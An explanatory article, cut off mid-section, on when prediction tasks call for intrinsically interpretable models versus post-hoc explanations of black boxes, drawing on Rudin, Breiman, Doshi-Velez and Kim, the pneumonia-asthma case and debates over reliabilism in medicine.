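# When a prediction task needs an interpretable model and when explaining a complex one is enough

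## Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

A predictive model uses facts about a case, such as a borrower's debts, to estimate something nobody yet knows, such as whether the borrower will repay. In machine learning, a computer fits such models to past cases. Some of these models are short enough to read. Others contain thousands or billions of numbers, and understanding them requires applying a second method after training. People who build and study these models disagree about when a task needs a readable model and when explaining a complex one is enough.

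Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into predictions. Researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of it. The survey *Explainable AI* notes that they often use the word interchangeably with "explainability". Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards are easier to tell apart than the two words, as a small example can show.

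Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will default on a loan (fail to pay it back). It has four facts about each applicant, all of which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists among the inputs to the credit scores of the American company FICO. The numbers in this example are invented. The bank's first model is a scorecard.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
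| Two or more late payments in the past two years | +3 |
| Debt payments above 40% of income | +2 |
| Accounts less than three years old on average | +1 |
| Five or more accounts in good standing | −2 |

The bank predicts default at 3 points or more. One applicant has made three late payments and spends 45% of her income on debt. Her accounts are six years old on average, and six are in good standing. Her total is 3 + 2 + 0 − 2 = 3, so the bank predicts that she will default. She can check the sum and see that with debt payments below 40% of her income she would have had 1 point and passed. It is just as easy to see that the card is crude, since it gives two late payments the same points as nine, and its four yes-or-no facts can distinguish only sixteen kinds of applicant.

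The bank's other model is an ensemble of 300 decision trees. Each tree applies its own series of tests to the exact figures and votes "default" or "repay". For the same applicant, 204 trees, or 68%, vote for default. If each tree has 40 possible end points, the ensemble has 12,000, which is too many for a loan officer to read. So the bank runs a separate program that probes the trained ensemble and breaks down its result. For the average applicant, 20% of the trees vote for default. For this applicant, the late payments add 31 percentage points, the debt adds 22, the age of the accounts adds 4 and the accounts in good standing subtract 9, for a total of 68%. This breakdown is a post-hoc explanation, a description of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

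The scorecard's points are the calculation itself, while the breakdown, though it looks similar, describes a calculation made by the 300 trees. If the applicant asks what would happen if she cut her debt payments to 35% of income, the bank can read the answer off the scorecard. With the complex model, it would have to run her new figures through all 300 trees, because the breakdown's "22" is the debt's share of this one prediction and need not equal the amount by which the vote would fall at 35%.

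The scorecard is an intrinsically interpretable model because the bank restricted its form so that people can see how it computes its predictions by reading it. The ensemble is a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses that term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that a company keeps secret. Its example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but its documentation suggests that people could read it if the vendor published it. The bank's 300 trees would be just as hard to follow if the bank published them, and the choice between reading a model and explaining it arises from this complicated kind of black box.

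### The families of models

Rudin traces scorecards to a criminological model of 1928, and physicians have since devised hundreds. A scorecard is a linear model, meaning that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, but it has few inputs and its weights are whole numbers. Logistic regression, the simple model usually included in comparisons, also computes a weighted sum, but its weights can take any value and a final step converts the sum into a probability.

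A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that fits the case gives the prediction. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm learned from Florida data to predict arrest within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines which question comes next, until the path ends at a leaf that holds the prediction.

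A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[y] is the expected outcome (for the bank, the probability of default), g is a fixed function that puts this probability on a scale where contributions can add up, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that an analyst can draw. The curve for late payments might climb steeply from zero to two late payments and then flatten, whereas the scorecard has a single step. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which analysts draw as heatmaps.

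The other two families, tree ensembles and neural networks, are the usual black boxes. A tree ensemble combines the votes of many trees, each grown on a slightly altered copy of the data. In a random forest, the kind of ensemble Breiman (2001) preferred in *Statistical Modeling*, the algorithm also considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each split, so that the trees differ from one another. A neural network passes the inputs through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Its individual weights seldom have a meaning in terms of loans or patients.

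### Measuring how well a model predicts

A model can fit past cases well and still fail on new ones. Analysts therefore hold back some of the data as a test set. Predictive accuracy is how well the model's predictions match the outcomes in that set. In a 1970s project to detect chlorine in chemical compounds, Breiman fitted his models to records of 25,000 compounds and tested them on the 5,000 he had held back. With small data sets, he left out a random tenth, fitted the model to the rest, measured the error on the tenth, and averaged the error over 100 repetitions.

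The simplest measure of predictive performance is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, but a useless model can score well on it. Breiman analysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting survival for every patient gives an error rate of only 20.6%. Logistic regression lowered this to 17.4%, an improvement of just 3.2 percentage points, and a random forest lowered it to 12.3%. Accuracy can mislead in the same way for loan defaults, because most borrowers repay.

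A second measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), is less sensitive to how rare the outcome is. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) showed that, for medical tests, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, if two borrowers who defaulted have scorecard totals of 5 and 2, and three who repaid have totals of 3, 1 and 0, they form six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter has the higher total in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. The AUC measures only ranking. Choosing the cut-off is a separate decision, as the statistics note *Diagnostic tests 3* points out.

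In the experiments of *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM had 0.900. This means that in a thousand random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would rank the positive case higher in about 917 pairs and the GAM in about 900. A task's accuracy gap is this kind of difference between the best black box and the best intrinsically interpretable model.

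### What it takes to understand a model

Lipton separates three levels at which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, using the inputs and the model's numbers, as the loan applicant did. It is decomposable if a person can state what each part means, even when the whole is too large to work through. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) describe a GAM with 46 inputs for deaths from pneumonia. Nobody will add that up in their head, but a doctor can judge the curve for heart rate by itself. The third level concerns the training algorithm instead of the finished model. For linear models, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, even on data nobody has tried yet. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers.

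In practice, a model can be transparent at one level and not at another. Every question in the bank's 300 trees is easy to understand ("is debt above 38% of income?"), so the ensemble is about as decomposable as a single tree, but its 12,000 leaves are too many for a reader to follow. Supposedly simple models can also grow too large to follow. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also warns against reading parts in isolation. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a reader who understands the weight may still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

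A person can follow a single prediction from a large tree without understanding the whole model, because the tree may have a thousand leaves while a prediction for one applicant may take only ten questions. Similarly, a local explanation accounts for a single prediction, like the bank's breakdown of the 68%, while a global explanation describes what the model does across all cases, such as which inputs its predictions depend on most. The difference hardly matters for the scorecard, since two late payments add 3 points for everybody. But the trees can make late payments count for more when debt is high, so an input that added 31 points for one applicant may add 10 for the next. Murdoch and colleagues observe that local scores can therefore carry much more information than one average score per input.

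### Restrict the model, or explain it afterwards

Murdoch and colleagues propose three standards for judging any attempt to understand a model. The first is predictive accuracy, because a model that predicts badly has captured little about the world and there is little to gain from reading it. Good average accuracy is not enough, because the errors may fall mostly on one group. A model that changes drastically when the analyst drops a few cases is not worth interpreting either. The second standard is descriptive accuracy, which others call fidelity. It is the degree to which a description captures what the model has learned. The scorecard meets this standard perfectly because the description is the model. The third is relevance, which is whether the description gives a particular audience insight into its own problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient wants something different from an engineer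 checking a classifier for racial discrimination.

Restricting the form of a model raises descriptive accuracy but may lower predictive accuracy, because the training algorithm has fewer models to choose from. Explaining a model after training leaves its predictions unchanged, so the success of this approach depends on whether the explanation is faithful and useful to its audience. Restricting the model is therefore advisable when the underlying relationship is fairly simple, because even a small set of models will contain a good one. Training a black box and explaining it afterwards is advisable when the relationship is so complex that only an intricate model predicts reasonably well.

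Researchers used the records of 12,586 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to build an interpretable rule list that predicts stroke within a year. The list has seven statements, the first of which gives patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body a 58.9% risk. It is about as accurate as competing models. In neuroscience, researchers instead explained complex models after training them. They trained neural networks to predict how cells in the visual system of macaque monkeys respond to pictures. The networks predicted well but gave little insight into what the cells respond to, so the researchers computed the images that would produce the highest output from a network. They did this for eighteen different models and looked for a consensus, since a pattern that depends on the choice of model probably reveals little about the cell.

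The advice is hard to apply because an analyst often can't tell in advance whether a relationship is simple. In satellite images of the Arctic, for example, cloud and ice look alike, and telling them apart pixel by pixel is difficult. By studying the data and talking to climate scientists, one group found three image features that were enough for a simple classifier to agree well with expert labels. Whether the relationship was simple depended on how the researchers described the images. When an interpretable model fails on raw inputs, the cause may be the choice of inputs rather than the task, so the failure alone doesn't show that a black box is needed.

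The rule also doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a clinical review, does consider them. It recommends classical readable models as the primary choice in high-stakes clinical settings where safety and regulation require transparency, but advises against them where relationships are highly nonlinear or involve complex interactions. Many medical tasks could fit both descriptions. Murdoch and colleagues resolve such conflicts according to the model's purpose, and say that descriptive accuracy can matter more when the aim is to audit a model for fairness.

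### Two defaults

Rudin would start from an interpretable model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation that cannot replace it must be wrong somewhere. She also finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs. She grants that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, but reports that she has not met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates her position as a burden of proof on whoever claims that an interpretable model would be much less accurate.

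Breiman wrote in 2001 that the soundest path is "to go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", because accurate models tend to be complex. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Using a forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter recognition test, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set. He did not think of this approach as giving up on understanding. In the hepatitis data, doctors who trusted the interpretable model, a logistic regression, would have looked at the wrong variables. Its weights pointed to inputs 7 and 11, while the forest pointed to 12 and 17. When he ran logistic regression again with input 12 alone, its error was 15.7%, lower than with all nineteen inputs.

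Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, objected at the time that he had seen no such conflict between accuracy and interpretability. On his data, he said, an elaborate scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered that an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, calls such results the norm wherever outcomes are noisy, meaning partly random even when all the inputs are known. Practitioners have tended to side with Breiman, and *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) attributes the prevailing preference for post-hoc explanation to an assumption that interpretable models must predict worse.

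Some recent evidence favours explaining a complex model afterwards. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the generalized additive model trailed the black box by 0.017 in AUC, and predictors built from the explanations alone performed nearly as well as the black box. The researchers conclude that an accurate black box with explanations loses little of what an interpretable model would have shown, but they acknowledge that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons.

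## What the task demands beyond accurate predictions

Rudin and Breiman disagree about how to arrive at an understandable model, but both assume that somebody needs to understand it. Some tasks don't require this. A machine can sort letters by postal code without anyone needing to know how it recognises the digits. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need to understand a model when they haven't been able to write down everything they want from it.

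### Incomplete specifications

A training algorithm optimizes a measure that a computer can calculate, such as the error rate on past cases. The people who will use the model usually want other things too. A bank wants its credit model not to discriminate, and a carmaker wants its driving software to be safe. Researchers have defined some privacy and fairness requirements mathematically, and a bank that adopts one of these definitions can measure whether its model complies without understanding how the model works. Other requirements cannot be fully specified, because nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car should pass or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this problem incompleteness.

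When a specification is incomplete, a model can score well on a test and still produce a bad result, because the score measures only what was specified. The model may have achieved that score in a way its users would reject if they saw it. Someone who can follow the model's reasoning can compare it with what they know but left out of the specification, and so notice what is missing. Interpretability is therefore a fallback for checks that nobody can turn into a measurement. Doshi-Velez and Kim present explanation as one of several ways to make such gaps visible.

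Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty, which can be calculated. Engineers who combine several sensor readings to locate a missile can work out how far off their estimate may be and plan for that. A bank with few records can do the same. If 30 of 200 borrowers defaulted, the bank estimates a default rate of 15%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. With 20,000 borrowers, the margin shrinks to half a point. But suppose the bank's loan officers approved all 20,000. The records don't show how the applicants they rejected would have behaved, so the half-point margin doesn't measure how wrong the model may be about them. More records of approved borrowers would narrow the margin without correcting that error.

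Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which specifications stay incomplete. In science, the goal is knowledge, which nobody can fully define. In safety work, engineers cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. Ethical requirements may be too abstract to encode, and a developer who protects the groups she has thought of can still overlook other biases. The people who built word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, discovered only afterwards that the embeddings contained gender bias. Sometimes the algorithm optimises a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system is designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Finally, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

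The five differ in how much understanding they require. A scientist who wants to understand how galaxies form needs more than a black box that correctly predicts their shapes. A hospital that must give up some accuracy for privacy may need only a graph of one against the other, without anyone looking inside the model.

The argument also doesn't settle the dispute between the two defaults. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain something or present it in terms a human can understand. A readable model could meet that definition, and so could a post-hoc explanation if it is faithful enough to reveal the gap.

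### When nobody needs an explanation

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, an explanation is unnecessary if unacceptable results have no significant consequences. It is also unnecessary if people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, all of which run without human intervention.

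Doshi-Velez and Kim don't say which condition each example meets. An ad server presumably qualifies because showing someone the wrong advertisement does almost no harm. Postal sorting arguably meets both conditions, since a misrouted letter is a small loss and every letter has one correct destination. Collision avoidance can only qualify through validation, because a mistake could kill everyone on board. If they are right to include it, high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

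Both conditions are harder to apply than the examples suggest. One badly chosen advertisement is harmless, but an ad server that showed well-paid jobs mainly to men would do harm even if no single error was serious. That harm is visible only in the pattern of errors, and someone has to think to look for it. Validation requires more than a good score on a test set, because the held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases and share their peculiarities. Real use brings cases from elsewhere and, if the outcomes become known, a record of mistakes. Weather forecasters, for example, can compare every forecast with the weather that follows.

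### What kind of understanding a task calls for

Tasks that require understanding may need only a glance at one case or a week's study of the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that several features of a task affect how much study it needs, which experiments with users could test.

Tasks differ in how much time people have to understand an explanation. A doctor at the bedside or an operator running a plant has to grasp it quickly, while a scientist or someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. In this respect, preventing medical errors is more like moderating social media posts than like analysing a large set of molecular data, because the doctor and the moderator both have to decide about a single case in a short time.

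The user's expertise also matters. A clinician who thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental disorders can process them as one unit (a "cognitive chunk"), while a layperson has to handle two separate facts. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms what they know. A hospital ethicist looking at the same model may care only whether its decisions are ethical.

It also matters whether the user needs a local explanation, which covers a single prediction, as a rejected loan applicant does, or a global one, which covers the whole model, as someone looking for bias does. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a generalized additive model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The model has more than 4,000 terms, too many to read through. For a single patient, the terms can be sorted by how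 much they add to the risk, and often fewer than a hundred are relevant. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the largest contributions came from 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. That list might be enough for the doctor planning the discharge, but a hospital administrator could not use it to check whether the model underestimates the risk for some group of patients.

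Finally, the explanation has to address the incomplete part of the specification. The gap may be in the inputs, in the penalties the designers assigned to different errors, or in the training algorithm. It can also be narrow or wide, as Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate with questions about the safety of a self-driving car. At the narrow end, an engineer has a list of specific scenarios to check, such as sensor readings that make the car leave the road by 10 centimetres. At the wide end, somebody is simply curious about how the car makes decisions. A general property such as safe urban driving falls between the two, and nobody has an exhaustive list of scenarios for it. The engineer can test her scenarios one by one without understanding the software, but a regulator who wants assurance about urban driving in general cannot rely on such tests alone, because they may miss a dangerous scenario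 that nobody listed.

### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a gap that a test score did not reveal comes from research on pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues recount that in the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one data set and a lead of about 0.02 on another. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

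Their reason was a rule found by a less accurate method, a program that learned if-then rules from one of the data sets. According to the rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below the average. Without that treatment, their risk is much higher than average.

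The records therefore answered a different question from the one the hospitals had. A model trained on them estimates

P(death | facts about the patient, usual treatment),

but someone deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know

P(death | facts about the patient, treatment at home).

A patient's risk with usual care may be close to their risk without it if they would get little special treatment anyway, but the two are far apart for asthma patients. Using the first risk in place of the second would send home people who need intensive care. Held-out data could not reveal this problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. A model that associated asthma with low risk would score better on them than one that did not.

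A hypothetical example shows how the error would affect a patient's care. In an additive model of this kind, each term adds to or subtracts from a risk score s, and the predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose a hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 15%. A woman whose other characteristics give her a score of −1.5 has a predicted risk of 18% and gets a bed. If she also has asthma, and the asthma term subtracts 0.4, her score falls to −1.9 and her predicted risk to 13%, so the hospital sends her home because of her asthma.

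Two decades after the original study, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its data sets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and has 46 facts about each, including age, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their most accurate model for pneumonia had 56 terms, one for each input and ten for pairs of inputs, which the algorithm selected from 1,035 possibilities. The table gives the AUC of five models on the pneumonia and readmission data.

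| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| The same with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (another ensemble method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The differences are small, and on the pneumonia data the additive models scored slightly higher than the ensembles. The table doesn't include the old neural networks, but a 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the new model as at least as accurate as the best of them.

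The new model also contained the asthma pattern, as any method trained on these records probably would, but a doctor could find it in the graph for asthma. She could then delete the term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Other graphs revealed problems that the researchers in the 1990s had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that contained no patients because any heart rate that staff had considered normal or hadn't measured was recorded as zero.

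These further discoveries support the original decision. In the 1990s, the researchers knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

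Editing a readable model also has limits. Deleting the asthma term gives asthma patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which still understates their risk at home. The records don't contain the right value, so somebody has to supply it from medical knowledge. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the graphs as causal, since some of them depend on which other inputs the model includes, as the vaccination weight does in Lipton's flu example.

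### What else would have caught it

In a lecture two years later, Caruana (2017) concluded more generally that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before a hospital can safely use it. He applied this even to a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients.

The pneumonia study only partly supports this. The researchers found the flaw by reading rules that another program had learned from the data, not by reading a neural network, and inferred that the networks must have learned the same pattern. A team that prefers a black box for its predictions could likewise train a readable model alongside it, just to find out what the data contain.

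The team could also test the network directly by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in each patient's record, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the predicted risk falls. It could repeat this for all 46 inputs, so nobody would have to suspect asthma in advance. A doctor looking at the results would probably have noticed the patterns for asthma, chest pain and lung disease. Patterns that involve several inputs are harder to find this way, because 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples.

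Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could have raised the problem before the model was trained, by asking what the recorded deaths represent. If the records had included each patient's treatment, and if some asthma patients had not gone to intensive care, even a simple model could have learned that asthma without intensive care is dangerous.

A trial in the hospital would not have revealed the error if the network had made predictions for new patients while doctors went on treating them as before. The asthma patients would have gone to intensive care and survived, so the predictions would have looked correct. The error would have appeared only when doctors acted on the predictions, and by then patients would have been harmed.

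The case is a strong argument that someone with medical knowledge should see how the predictions depend on each input before a hospital acts on them, though it does not prove that only a readable model can be safe. With a readable model, that person can see every term, whereas probing a black box shows only how predictions respond to the changes the team thought to try.

### Trusting what works

Some philosophers think that the demand for understanding rests on a mistaken picture of medicine. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls their position reliabilism, the view that accuracy matters more than explainability, and attributes it to the philosopher Alex London (2019), among others. London's argument begins with treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise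 mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments backed by convincing explanations, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted that theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers had to stop the trial early because these people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

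Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors seldom know that much, so one argument against requiring interpretable models in medicine is that a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than an explanation of why it should. A doctor's own judgement about an unusual patient is also opaque, often even to the doctor. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will miss a correct diagnosis that the more accurate model would have given.

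London also argues that the pneumonia model, which gave asthma patients a low risk, was right about who dies under standard care. A hospital could use it to find patients who need more than standard care, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide whom to send home. A readable model might even encourage such mistakes, because people are tempted to treat a plausible association as a cause. London would have regulators approve models for particular tasks, somewhat as they approve drugs for particular conditions. A hospital could use a model only for the task on which tests had established its accuracy, and only after a trial had compared it with current practice on outcomes that matter to patients.

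This correctly identifies what went wrong, but not how anyone would have noticed. The researchers in the 1990s realised that their records were unsuitable for their purpose because they read a rule that made no medical sense. If they hadn't seen that rule, they might well have sincerely described the network as validated for triage.

Milder opponents of the demand for interpretability, the pragmatists, consider opacity a problem only where it gets in the way of some purpose. They therefore expect anyone who objects to a black box to name the purpose and the people concerned. Grote, himself a pragmatist, places Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) in this camp. Doshi-Velez and Kim could accept most of the pragmatist position, since they also treat interpretability as a means to other ends.

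*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) begins with a serious objection to relying on post-hoc explanations. If a black box classifies skin lesions and a second program produces a heat map meant to show how it reached its result, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first one correctly. If she can't follow the second program either, she has the same problem with it that she had with the first. The objection doesn't apply to a scorecard, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma also worry that building readable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but whether it does depends on how much accuracy such models lose.

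Their alternative is computational reliabilism. A doctor may trust a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that its next dose is right, even if none of them can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

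- developers compare the program's output with known solutions and with experimental data;
- they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of its simplifications;
- the methods behind the program have a history of successes and failures;
- experts judge the program and its results.

In medicine, they put most weight on the experts, partly because the same program can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. They mention that Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

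Durán and Jongsma introduce their theory as one that does not require transparency, but they later describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. They leave open how this fits with their theory. They also argue that reliability alone does not justify acting on a prediction. For example, a program may correctly warn that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the program and put safety first, but they still have to decide what to do, as the patient does in other cases.

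### What validation covers

The main weakness of reliabilism is that a validation covers only the conditions in which it was done. Grote argues that this limits models much more than drugs. Once a randomised trial has established what a drug does, doctors can apply the finding in other hospitals with some confidence. A model may fail in the next hospital because staff there label their data differently, treat other kinds of patients or use another camera. He cites a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were highly accurate in tests, but many relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such cues can predict illness well in images from one set of sources but be useless in images from another.

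A reliabilist can reply that the remedy is to validate models in more hospitals. That would help, and Grote grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. Developers could train on data so varied that few cases are new to the model, or remove the misleading cues. Grote doubts that either would be enough in medicine, where privacy rules keep data sets small and images contain too many possible cues to remove them all. Much therefore depends on whether testers can list the conditions that matter. Unless they know that a network relies on shoulder position, for example, they may run twenty tests without including the one it would fail.

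Doctors also need to know when to overrule a model. Average accuracy helps little with this, since a doctor who knows that a model is right 95 times out of 100 still doesn't know which five predictions are wrong. A doctor who can see that a prediction rests on a medically meaningless cue has a reason to ignore the prediction. Grote favours interpretable models, though he doubts that very simple ones are feasible in clinical practice. He has more hope for neural networks with interpretable parts, such as one that examines mammograms by comparing cases, as radiologists do.

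Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments but distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say their critics' most prominent worry is the use of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against the charge that preferring it over accuracy is a "lethal prejudice", London's phrase for a blanket preference for simpler models.

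More recently, researchers have tended to look for when each side is right. In a 2025 review of the arguments about medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but no equally strong case against medical AI that merely lacks an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of systems that need no explanation, by contrast, all run without human intervention. The two positions are compatible if autonomy is acceptable only for systems with a long record on a narrow task, which medical systems rarely have.

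Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply reliabilism to astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to produce images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many different images fit them, and the algorithms that choose among these images need additional assumptions, for example about smoothness. Analysis also takes years, which makes fast machine-learning methods attractive. Doboszewski and Elder would trust opaque methods only where other methods can independently check the results, and where such checks exist they see little need for interpretable methods. They worry more about the data on which a network might train. Astronomers study Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, using simulations of hot plasma, and do not fully understand why those simulations succeed or fail. As with the pneumonia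 records, the fault would be present before training began. But an astronomer who could read the resulting network might not recognise the fault, because nobody has independent knowledge of the plasma to match what doctors know about asthma.

Doboszewski and Elder suggest that if researchers can show that opaque methods are reliable in a field as difficult as astronomical imaging, they can plausibly do so in many easier ones. That may be too optimistic about medicine. Astronomers can apply several methods to the same observations and withhold an image until the methods agree. A hospital can get a second opinion from a doctor, but it often has to act within hours, and it cannot find out afterwards what would have happened to the patient if it had acted differently.

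### One requirement for every task

The two sides agree that validation can make a black box acceptable. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt systems that have been thoroughly validated in use, and London would allow a black box only for tasks on which it has been validated. Neither position supports a single requirement for all tasks. Requiring every model to be understandable would force postal services to explain how their machines recognise digits, which would benefit nobody. A good test score is not always enough either, since the pneumonia networks scored well and were still rejected.

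The stakes alone don't determine whether a task demands more than accurate predictions. Collision avoidance and pneumonia triage are both matters of life and death, but only triage had a gap between the recorded outcomes and the decision. High stakes make it more important to close such a gap, but they don't cause it. A better criterion is whether the model's accuracy was measured under the conditions in which people will use it, including any changes that its use causes. Reading a postal code doesn't change where the letter should go, whereas sending asthma patients home because their predicted risk is low removes the treatment that made it low. When using a model changes the outcome it predicts, past accuracy is weak evidence, and people need another way to check what the predictions are based on.

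People who deal with the same model can also need different things from it. A bank's risk managers may be content with a long record of accurate predictions, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know the model's general patterns and a rejected applicant may have a legal right to reasons. These needs alone don't determine whether to use a readable model or an explained black box. If a readable model is just as accurate, as it was for pneumonia, there is little reason to use a black box and probe it from outside. The choice is difficult only when the readable model is less accurate.

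## Why simple models can match complex ones on noisy tasks

Breiman (2001) called the conflict he saw between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma", after Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are better. Rudin replied in 2025 that the conflict usually disappears on noisy tasks. She builds on another observation in Breiman's paper, that many very different models often describe the same data about equally well. If there are enough good models, she argues, some are likely to be simple.

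### Many good models for one data set

Many different models can predict about equally well on the same data. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If an analyst wants a linear model that uses only five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose them. Many of the resulting equations typically have errors within 1% of the lowest, and each makes different variables look important. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, starting from different random weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

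Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the effect formally. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the loss of a model f on the training data, for example the share of cases it gets wrong. If f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

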